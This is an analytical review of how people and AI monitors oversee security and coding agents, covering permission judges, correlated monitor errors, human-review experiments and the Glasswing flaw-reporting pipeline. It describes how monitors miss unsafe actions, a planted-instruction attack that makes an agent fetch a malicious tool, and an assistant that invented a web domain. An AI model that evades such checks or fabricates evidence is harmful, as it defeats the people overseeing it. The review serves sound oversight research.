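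*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode in April, before these improvements. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the unsafe actions in 128 situations where the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous. Many of the risky actions were file edits, which never reach the judge, so a miss rate for the judge alone leaves them out. This matters for patching because a patch is an edit inside the project folder. Auto mode lets it through, so a person or a separate test has to find any flaw.

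### Errors that monitor and agent share

A monitor is most useful if it is right when the agent is wrong. If the agent and the monitor each misjudge one attack in ten and their errors are unrelated, both fail on one attack in a hundred. If they always fail on the same attacks, both fail on one in ten, and the monitor catches none of the agent's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. It covered more than 350 models, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which warns that using different providers does not guarantee that models will fail independently. *StepShield* and *The Agent Knew* both measure how often a monitor is right, but not whether it fails on the same attacks that fool the agent.

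One reason is that some cases are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of the same model on a task that involved working out what teammates believe. Differences in difficulty alone were enough to make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. Copies of some models also shared errors that difficulty didn't explain, and mixing different models removed only those. A judge might also be lenient towards models from its own family, but the evidence is mixed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged a Claude agent's failures too leniently, while one OpenAI model favoured an OpenAI agent and another did the opposite.

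Monitors can also fail together because they read the same evidence. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small language models that approved or rejected payments. Each model checked the payment against one of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's supplier records. When false evidence in a source reliably led models to approve a fraud, it affected only the models that read that source, regardless of who developed them. Requiring approval from models reading at least two different sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4 per cent and was no safer.

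Requiring two sources still failed under one attack, in which only the readers of a single source would approve a correct payment. Adding a conventional program that compares the records' fields closed this gap for the attacks Zanolini measured, because persuasive text cannot influence such a program. Payments suit this approach because independent records exist. For an alert about a strange login, the monitor could check the staff travel calendar while the agent reads the computer's logs, which an intruder may have altered, but many alerts have no such second record.

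The readout shares the agent's errors most directly, because it detects whether the agent's model represents an action as forbidden. In tests where planted instructions deceived the agents, the original readout flagged only 7 to 9 per cent of the resulting actions. After Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrated it on 29 tasks from the same test, it flagged 88 to 89 per cent. But no recalibration helped when agents broke a rule without knowing it. A readout would therefore probably give no warning if an agent closed an alert because it mistook an attack for the backup software.

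Fayyazi and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Until the fact that decides whether a task is permitted appears in the agent's context, the permitted and forbidden versions of the task look identical, so a monitor that sees only what the agent has seen can do no better than guess. To do better, the monitor has to look up the fact itself. In a trial with gpt-oss, a monitor that did this reduced violations from 13.7 to 4.2 per cent, but the agent's task success rate fell by 4.6 percentage points.

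### Decisions left to people

People decide what the monitor should enforce. According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation can name the repositories and services it trusts, and list actions that auto mode must always refuse or always ask about. Auto mode applies those lists before the judge reviews anything. By default, the judge never approves sending code or secrets outside, and a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

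People also have to make clear what they have agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to tidy up some work does not obviously permit overwriting its history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A short question to the user would settle many of these cases.

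Then there are the requests that a monitor cannot settle. Fayyazi and colleagues first had a language model approve or deny each flagged action, and it refused 139 of 521 requests that the test's own rules allowed. When they gave it the option of passing unclear cases to a person, it kept nearly all the authorised work going, and people saw 25 per cent of the requests. (They calculated this from recorded requests, not live runs.)

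The hypothetical centre's remaining workload depends on the agent's model. During authorised work, the four models triggered between 0.015 and 0.51 requests per run. At 10,000 investigations a day, that is 150 to 5,100 requests, and if a quarter reach a person, between 3 and 106 hours of review. The workload is probably towards the lower end, because every task in the experiment contained an action that needed permission, while most triage runs involve only searching logs.

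Anthropic reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than human testers did, but it still recommends that users themselves review the agent's actions when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

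## Experiments on people who check security AI

Reviewing high-stakes actions, as Anthropic advises, relies on people noticing the dangerous ones. In a few experiments, researchers planted mistakes or dangerous requests in an AI system's output and counted how many the reviewers caught.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent made by his employer, Microsoft, that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. He recruited 167 outside security analysts, gave each a queue of 25 emails to judge as malicious or harmless, and divided them at random into three groups:

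- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, and nothing mentioned an AI system.
- The "aware" group (56 people) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first. Each email came with the agent's verdict and a short explanation. Bono told this group that about 80 per cent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of its harmless verdicts were correct.
- The "blind" group (59 people) had the same order as the aware group, but did not know that an AI system had set it.

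The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono added errors to each queue by labelling one malicious email harmless and one harmless email malicious. He replaced their explanations with ones that fitted the false verdicts. For instance, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a genuine one. Analysts who took part in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. They scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

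In normal use, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. Bono had the aware group judge all 25 emails, then calculated how they would have done if they had seen only the flagged ones. They would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, assuming the agent made no mistakes. The gain falls to 3.1 times in Bono's pessimistic case, where the agent's precision and recall are both 80 per cent and a fifth of all emails are malicious, instead of about 12 per cent.

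The pessimistic case is partly realistic, because Microsoft also measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80 per cent on large samples. Bono's figure of 5.0, for 80 per cent accuracy and the ordinary share of malicious emails, may be the most realistic. In every case, about four-fifths of the gain came from not reading the closed emails, and the rest came from the verdicts and explanations.

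Analysts can find more attacks per minute but fewer in total. With an agent that was 80 per cent accurate, the agent and analysts together found 70 per cent of the malicious emails, while the control group found 79 per cent. After allowing for differences in experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points. This is not statistically significant, and he concludes that the extra speed does not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to establish that. A calculation from the reported p-value shows that the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better with the agent, and Bono's own example of an acceptable difference was 3 points.

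The article's figures for reviewing time seem to have the wrong units. It lists averages of 1.8 to 2.8 seconds for each type of email but 50 seconds or more for all emails together, which is impossible. The numbers make sense if the shorter times are minutes per email and the longer ones are minutes for the whole queue. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each take 50 minutes, close to the article's 50.5 for the aware group. The control group took about 57 minutes, but the difference is not significant.

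### How analysts responded to wrong verdicts

The table shows how often analysts misjudged an email, depending on the agent's verdict. The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict.

| Email and agent's verdict | Errors in the aware group | Errors in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly closed | 14% | 35% |
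| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly closed | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, 46 per cent of analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. Each analyst had one such email, so these figures represent about 26 of 56 people and nine of 52. Analysts raised far fewer false alarms when they saw correct "harmless" verdicts. Verdicts of "malicious" made no significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Bono takes this as a sign that analysts investigate flagged emails themselves rather than simply approving the agent's verdict.

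Analysts had reason to trust the harmless verdicts more, because Bono had told them that 95 per cent of these were correct. The order of the emails may also have had an effect. The aware group always saw the wrongly closed attack after the flagged emails, in a long run of harmless ones, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help to separate the two effects. However, Bono reports error rates by verdict only for the aware and control groups.

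The figures for flagged emails also raise doubts about the human check that Microsoft keeps. Suppose an agent with 80 per cent precision flags 100 emails, 80 of which are malicious. At the trial's error rates, analysts would correctly clear about nine of the 20 harmless emails but wrongly clear about ten of the malicious ones. The review would therefore do more harm than good if a missed attack matters four times as much as a false alarm, as in Bono's scoring. Analysts at work might do better because they can phone the supposed sender or look for related alerts, whereas in the trial they had only a folder of evidence about each email.

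### Reviewing closed cases with the verdict hidden

Bono concludes that people should not review the emails the agent closes. He argues that reviewers tend to agree with the agent, so the review takes time and adds little protection.

Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54 per cent of the attacks the agent had closed, and those who saw no verdict caught 83 per cent. The problem may instead be showing analysts the verdict, in which case an organisation could have people review a sample of closed emails without telling them what the agent decided. This is an inference, because no group in the trial reviewed only closed emails.

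The table gives a rough estimate of what such a review might achieve. It assumes 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious, and an agent with 80 per cent precision and recall. The agent closes 880 emails, including 24 malicious ones, so a random sample of 100 closed emails would contain two or three attacks on average. The table applies the trial's error rates and reviewing times to that sample.

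| Review of 100 closed emails | Attacks in the sample | Attacks caught | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict shown | 2.7 | 1.5 | 14 | 3 hours |
| Verdict hidden | 2.7 | 2.3 | 34 | 4 hours |

Reviewers who can't see the agent's verdict catch about 50% more attacks but raise more than twice as many false alarms. A reviewer's disagreement should therefore prompt a closer look at the email, but shouldn't overturn the agent's verdict by itself. False alarms would be a bigger problem in the hypothetical security operations centre, where only one closed alert in 9,891 is an attack. If analysts misjudged harmless alerts as often as the control group misjudged harmless emails, a daily audit of 300 alerts would produce about 105 disagreements, nearly all of them mistaken. Spending five minutes rechecking each one would add almost nine hours to the 25 that the audit already takes.

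Reviewers can also abandon a correct judgement after seeing the AI's verdict. In *Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), 50 members of the public judged text messages, read an AI system's verdict and explanation, and then judged the messages again. The researchers had crafted one phishing message that the system wrongly called legitimate. At first, 24 of the 50 participants recognised it as phishing, but 18 of those 24 changed their minds after reading the explanation.

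Ghanem's scheme requires reviewers to form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. The result from Wang and colleagues suggests that this gives little protection if reviewers can then revise that view. Recording the first judgement and sending any disagreement to a second person would probably be safer. Trained analysts may be harder to sway than the public, but nearly half of Bono's analysts also accepted a wrong "harmless" verdict.

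Other studies give some support for hiding the AI's verdict. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about educational tutoring, people who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the questions where the AI was wrong. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for intrusion alerts that picks out relevant data and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, but recommends no verdict. In a small test with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy was 21.1 per cent higher and checking time 24 per cent lower with the assistant than without it. Because the test didn't include a version that gave a verdict, it can't show whether one would have done worse.

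### Anthropic's dangerous command

Bono's analysts knew that their whole task was to find attacks, but people who approve a coding agent's actions are usually trying to get something else done. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people notice danger in that situation. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where the agent asked for permission before acting. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the request did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had been changed.

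The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same.

This decline is in the same direction as Turan's assumed fatigue curve, but his reviewers start at 100 per cent. Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so tiredness explains only a small part of the failure. It may explain even less, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the swap was timed at random or how many testers had already seen 50 requests. If the timing was not random, the testers who had seen the most requests may have been those who clicked through without reading from the start.

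The testers also had no stake in the outcome. They weren't working on their own code, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do real damage. An administrator who protects an employer's network has more reason to read carefully. Even so, developers with their own projects to protect report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

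Some requests are hard to judge even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts often show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it lets any code in the script run. This difficulty is less of an excuse in Anthropic's test if the commands were as clearly dangerous as the company says.

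Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it published the result to justify making auto mode the default. The article also gives no false alarm rate for people or auto mode in this test, which matters because a reviewer who rejected every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. An independent experiment would be useful, and people scored much better in the closest one so far.

### A test with plainly worded requests

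In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, each described in a plain sentence. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide whether to allow each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of those the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

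Several things could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The requests described consequences anyone can understand, such as spending $25. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, which frequently reminded people to stay alert, and they made only 18 decisions. The 59.6 per cent may even understate how attentive they were, because nearly nine in ten approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many probably welcomed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68 per cent of the unwanted actions.

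Yan also tested whether people catch more unrequested actions when they see fewer requests. For a second group, of 44 people, a language model allowed eight of the 18 actions in advance and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the group that decided on everything. Since the model had allowed none of these actions itself, a person had approved every one that got through. Fewer interruptions gave no visible benefit in a session this short, though they might after 50 requests.

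A third group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested, more than either of the other groups did. The comparison is imperfect because "never" rules had already blocked some actions and Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment. Still, it suggests that a rule gives little protection when it only postpones the decision.

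### The attacks that both miss

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed in August 2026 that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but objected that a check which stops 89 per cent of dangerous commands still lets 11 per cent through. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Anthropic's figures suggest that having people check the commands the classifier allows would hardly help. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those 116. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for auto mode alone. The testers stopped 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. More attentive reviewers might stop more of the missed commands, but some may simply be harder for both people and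 models to recognise.

Willison worries most about an attack that looks harmless when it comes up for approval. He imagines a software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some files using a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and a person who read the same ordinary-looking command would probably approve it too. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

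### Whether explanations help

Reviewers might catch more mistakes if they knew why the system reached its verdict. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendation about a security alert. One was a bar showing the system's confidence, and another was a reason in two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual explanation, told users what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would rank lower if the source address were not on a list of known threats. The fourth combined the confidence bar with a written reason that users could open underneath.

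The 24 participants, half security analysts and half graduate students, each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation. The workload score is the participants' own rating of how demanding the task was.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% |
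| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar and written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants did significantly better with the counterfactual and combined versions than with the other two, and the difference between those two versions was not significant. The experiment can't show that explanations offset opacity, because every participant saw some kind of explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also does not report separately how people did when the recommendation was wrong. If the recommendations were mostly right, a more persuasive explanation would raise accuracy simply by making people follow them more often. She notes that less experienced participants sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, and she warns that the sample is too small for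 broad conclusions.

The text-message study by Wang and colleagues was larger and did include a wrong verdict. In its first part, 125 people judged ten messages before and after they read the system's verdict and explanation. The system was right about all ten, and people's accuracy rose from 71 to 93 per cent. The second part repeated this with the 50 people mentioned earlier, whose accuracy on the same ten messages rose from 71 to 94 per cent. On the one message where the system was wrong, most of the people who had first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. People therefore tended to follow the system whether it was right or wrong, but the study doesn't show whether the verdict or the explanation persuaded them, because the two always appeared together.

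*Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found the same pattern outside security. People who read a language model's reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer, accepted the answer more often whether or not it was correct. Only a display with arguments for and against the answer made them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. That display resembles the evidence for and against each attack type that Singh and colleagues showed, so it seems worth testing with analysts.

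In other security studies, advice helped people but could mislead them when it was wrong. Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 489 people for *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* and found that advice about a specific email worked better than general tips, but that inaccurate advice could make people worse at detecting phishing. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with a language model were more accurate on routine tasks, such as ranking passwords, but sometimes followed its mistakes on harder ones, such as choosing defences against complex attacks.

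Wang and colleagues suggest wording the two verdicts differently. The system could say plainly that a message is phishing, but when it finds nothing wrong, it could say that it lacks the evidence to decide, and recommend a safe action such as opening the company's official website. This might make people less likely to be misled when the system misses a phishing message, although they would probably soon ignore a warning that appeared on every harmless message.

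A confidence score has a different problem, which is that users have to know at what level to act. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for this:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

An analyst should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack exceeds t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, t is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The analyst should therefore escalate an alert that the system rates as 85 per cent likely to be harmless, though many people would close it. Chowdhury and Tanvir found that a badly matched display led to more missed attacks, but they simulated the analysts with fixed rules, such as escalating only above 70 per cent. They have proposed an experiment with people but have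 not yet run it.

### Where people add something

The table compares how often people caught a bad item in the experiments that planted them. The tasks differ too much for a ranking.

| Experiment | Situation | Share of items that were bad | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Analysts, no verdict | 20% | 83% |
| Bono | Analysts, wrong "harmless" verdict | 20% | 54% |
| Yan | Public, approving each action | 39% | 60% |
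| Wang and colleagues | Public, before the wrong verdict | 55% | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | Public, after the wrong verdict | 55% | 12% |
| Anthropic | Paid testers, approving each command | One command per session | 14% |

People were most useful when they judged a case for themselves and had evidence they could understand. They helped much less after a machine had told them nothing was wrong. They also did badly when they had to pick out one dangerous request while busy with another task. On this evidence, people use their time better when they examine a few cases independently than when they approve a long series of commands, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

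Bad items are much rarer in real security work than in these tests. In every experiment except Anthropic's, at least one item in five was bad. In the hypothetical centre, one alert in a thousand is bad, and at the centre that Yang and colleagues measured, the figure was one in ten thousand. People may well look less carefully when they almost never find anything, so even the 83 per cent that Bono's control group achieved is probably too high to expect in an audit of closed alerts.

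The experiments also lasted about an hour at most, if Bono's times are in minutes, so they can't show what happens over a full shift, or over the years in which Mitchell and colleagues expect skills to fade. None tested how analysts handle a request to isolate a server while an intruder is active, whether someone watching an agent can stop it in time, or whether reviewers find a planted flaw in a patch. The researchers chose messages and commands that might fool people, but no attacker adapted to the reviewers, for example by learning which explanations they tend to believe.

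## What happens in live use

In an experiment, researchers plant the errors, so they know which ones people missed. When they observe people at their normal work, the stakes and habits are real, but usually nobody knows how many errors there were. Researchers have now observed people triaging alerts, finding and fixing software flaws, and using coding agents, where answering a permission prompt is a security decision.

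### An AI companion at a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months of fieldwork in the security operations centre of a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as junior analysts and built an agent called the Companion, which other analysts could use during the last four months. When an analyst gives it a ticket (the record of an alert), the Companion searches the logs, identifies the device and person involved, checks outside addresses against lists of known threats, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The analyst decides what to file.

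The Companion can use only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes time but can't disable an account or close a ticket. If a run exceeds its time limit, the software stops it and reports a failure. The language model runs on a single computer inside the centre, which keeps names and internal addresses on the university's own network.

Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets. Six analysts worked on these tickets, but three of them handled 100 of them. The analysts reused at least part of the draft text on 91 per cent of tickets, but kept the verdict on only 67 per cent and the recommendation on 69 per cent. On 34 tickets they deleted the Companion's recommended action, and they never added a stronger one.

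Of the three heaviest users, one said the Companion saved half their time, another said 40 per cent, and the third said ten minutes per ticket. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30 to 50 per cent. The measured times only partly support this. Two of the three users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and had estimated that the same work took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes by hand, respectively. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, but had estimated 8 minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Nobody timed the manual work, so the size of the saving depends on the analysts' estimates. The clock also kept running during interruptions, so the measured times are, if anything, too long.

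A tool that leaves every decision to a person still takes a lot of staff time when there are many alerts. At 7.6 minutes per ticket, the hypothetical centre's 10,000 daily alerts would take about 1,267 staff hours a day. The Companion suits a centre where people already read every ticket and want to read them faster.

### Whether reuse means that analysts checked

The high rate of reuse could mean that the analysts checked the drafts and found them good, or it could reflect automation bias. Banstola and colleagues think the analysts stayed alert, and some evidence supports this. The analysts changed the verdict on a third of the tickets and added their own screenshots to 51, which suggests that they often looked things up themselves. One analyst noticed a suspicious web domain in a draft, asked where it had come from, and found that the Companion had invented it.

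The direction of the changes is less reassuring, because nearly all of them made the verdict less serious. The Companion classified 38 tickets as benign, 40 as uncertain and 30 as malicious. The published counts imply that analysts lowered the severity of 34 verdicts and raised it for two. They kept all 38 benign verdicts.

All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But in Bono's trial, 46 per cent of analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the attack. If two of the 38 tickets had been attacks wrongly marked harmless, and the university's analysts had missed attacks at the same rate, they would have had about a one in five chance of missing both, and the study would have counted both tickets as agreement. Banstola and colleagues say they did not measure accuracy, and suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets.

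Some of the analysts' corrections drew on knowledge the Companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign, 15 were alerts about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at a university often set up such connections for their own projects. Closing these alerts is probably right, but it would also help an intruder who used the same service.

On 26 tickets, the analysts also deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. An auditor who sees only the filed reports can't pick out the doubtful cases, so the centre would have to sample from the Companion's own records instead.

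### Evidence that analysts can check quickly

The Companion's first version described the results of its searches in text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then had the software take a screenshot of each page it consulted and attach it to the draft. Use rose soon afterwards, and in the last four weeks analysts used the Companion on 48 per cent of all tickets.

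Banstola and colleagues conclude that people adopt such a tool when they can verify its output without redoing the work. A language model can invent a sentence about a search result, but the screenshots come from the software that runs the searches, and the model can't produce them because it handles only text. The analyst can therefore check a claim without knowing how the model reached it, which remedies one effect of the model's opacity with little effort.

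A genuine screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. In the one clear error among the tickets where the two sides flatly disagreed, the alert's documentation mentioned a known malware program as an example. The Companion looked it up and reported it as though it were on the university's computer. A screenshot of the malware's entry in a threat database would have been genuine but irrelevant. Screenshots also don't show which searches the Companion failed to make.

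The study provides little evidence on whether the screenshots made people check more. Use may have risen partly because analysts always attach screenshots to their reports, and the Companion now did this for them. A similar doubt applies to the instructions, which analysts could rewrite. Median similarity between draft and final report was 70 per cent under the original instructions and 98 per cent under instructions that analysts had written, but it was already 94 per cent under a version that changed only the layout. Analysts may accept a draft more readily because it looks like their own work.

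The setting probably encouraged caution, because managers gave access only to experienced analysts, the tool had no official status, and analysts signed the reports themselves. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether people would trust the tool more if the centre formally adopted it. By the last two weeks, one of the heaviest users was saying "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That is an early sign of the dependence that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, although four months is too short to show any loss of skill.

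### Other security operations centres

Analysts elsewhere seem to use language models more sparingly. Banstola and colleagues summarise a study by Singh and colleagues (separate from the ContextBuddy test) in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months, or about seven per analyst a month. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding what was going on, interpreting raw technical records and improving their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. Checking is easier in this kind of use because the analyst has already read the evidence and is asking about one part of it.

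Banstola and colleagues also cite interviews with 28 security professionals from 26 organisations. Many interviewees used language models but worried about reliability, the work of verification and leaks of confidential data. In a study by Kramer and colleagues, which the same paper cites, 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while analysts who worked with the model could produce better ones with less effort.

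Microsoft's agent closes alerts by itself, but none of these centres let their AI system do so. The centres therefore provide no evidence about how often people find attacks among alerts that a system has closed.

### Flaws that wait for a human check

The best public record of human review in software security comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which the company and its partners use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. The report *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) found that progress was limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer by how fast flaws could be found.

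Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The models produce candidate flaws. Six outside security firms reproduce some of these, judge how serious they are and write reports for the program's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers have asked to see every finding. The table compares the November figures with those The Decoder (2026) gave for May. The last column shows the average daily increase over the 164 days between the two counts.

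| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" for the number of flaws it reports, and the table supports this. The models found more than three candidates for every one that the firms reviewed. By November, 31,590 candidates had not been through outside review. At the average pace since May, the firms would need more than three years to work through them, even if the models found nothing new. (Some of these have already gone straight to maintainers.)

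Like review, reporting and fixing limit how quickly flaws are resolved. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of its findings through the reviewed route. Some of the rest were presumably duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the others. Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported 21 a day, so faster validation alone would mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue. According to Techzine, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

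This bottleneck did not appear in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which counted an acceptable patch as soon as a system had written it. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed only when the maintainers have released the fix, and even then many users may not have installed it.

### How often the reports are right

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, so they had to review about 17 findings for each false report they removed. Removing false reports seems a poor return on that labour by itself, but the firms also corrected the model's severity ratings. Maintainers who can fix only a few flaws a week need accurate ratings to choose which ones to fix. In May, according to The Decoder, the firms confirmed about 91 per cent of the findings as real, but only 62 per cent as high or critical in severity. The model had rated all of these as high or critical, so more than a quarter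 were real but less serious than their ratings indicated.

Maintainers can reach a very different result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

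Part of the gap comes from what people count as a real flaw. Anthropic's figure includes findings that somebody had already reported, and faults that maintainers won't fix because an attacker can't normally reach the code. A maintainer may reject both. The firms also concentrated on the findings that seemed most serious, so their rate may not hold for those that seemed less serious. Stenberg's rate may not be typical either, because curl is only one program and its developers have dealt with security reports for many years.

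The difference matters most for the 3,225 findings that Anthropic had sent directly by November. They would contain about 190 false reports if 94.2 per cent were valid, but about 1,800 if curl's experience were typical. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, would have to identify the false ones. Anthropic has since launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves. This removes the company's reviewers as a bottleneck but moves the checking to people who already can't keep up with repairs. Anthropic also plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Such a short deadline would add to the pressure on maintainers.

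Outsiders can check only some of these numbers. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, found it odd that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of an unfixed flaw, since attackers could use them. It partly addresses the objection by publishing a ledger with a hash for each finding, a code computed from the finding's text that changes if the text does. Outsiders can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten a finding once its details are published, but they can't judge whether the finding is correct until then.

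*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck, counted 7,349 entries. Anthropic had marked 1,654 of them as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, together 28 per cent of the ledger. VulnCheck asks how the 94.2 per cent figure accounts for these entries. It also found only 217 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629. The two may use different rules for when a flaw counts as fixed. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small share of the reported flaws.

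### Delegation under a deadline

Some security work has a deadline, though *Project Glasswing* does not. Tang, Janis and colleagues observed 41 people, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour hacking competition (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). The teams had to break into programs prepared for the competition and recover hidden text from each. They could use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations with it, 2,299 messages in all.

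Many participants had meant to work alongside the assistant, but as time ran short they handed it whole tasks. Less experienced people often repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. Participants trusted the AI's output less after the competition than before it. People can therefore delegate more to a system without trusting it more, so the Companion's heavy use does not prove that analysts had found it reliable.

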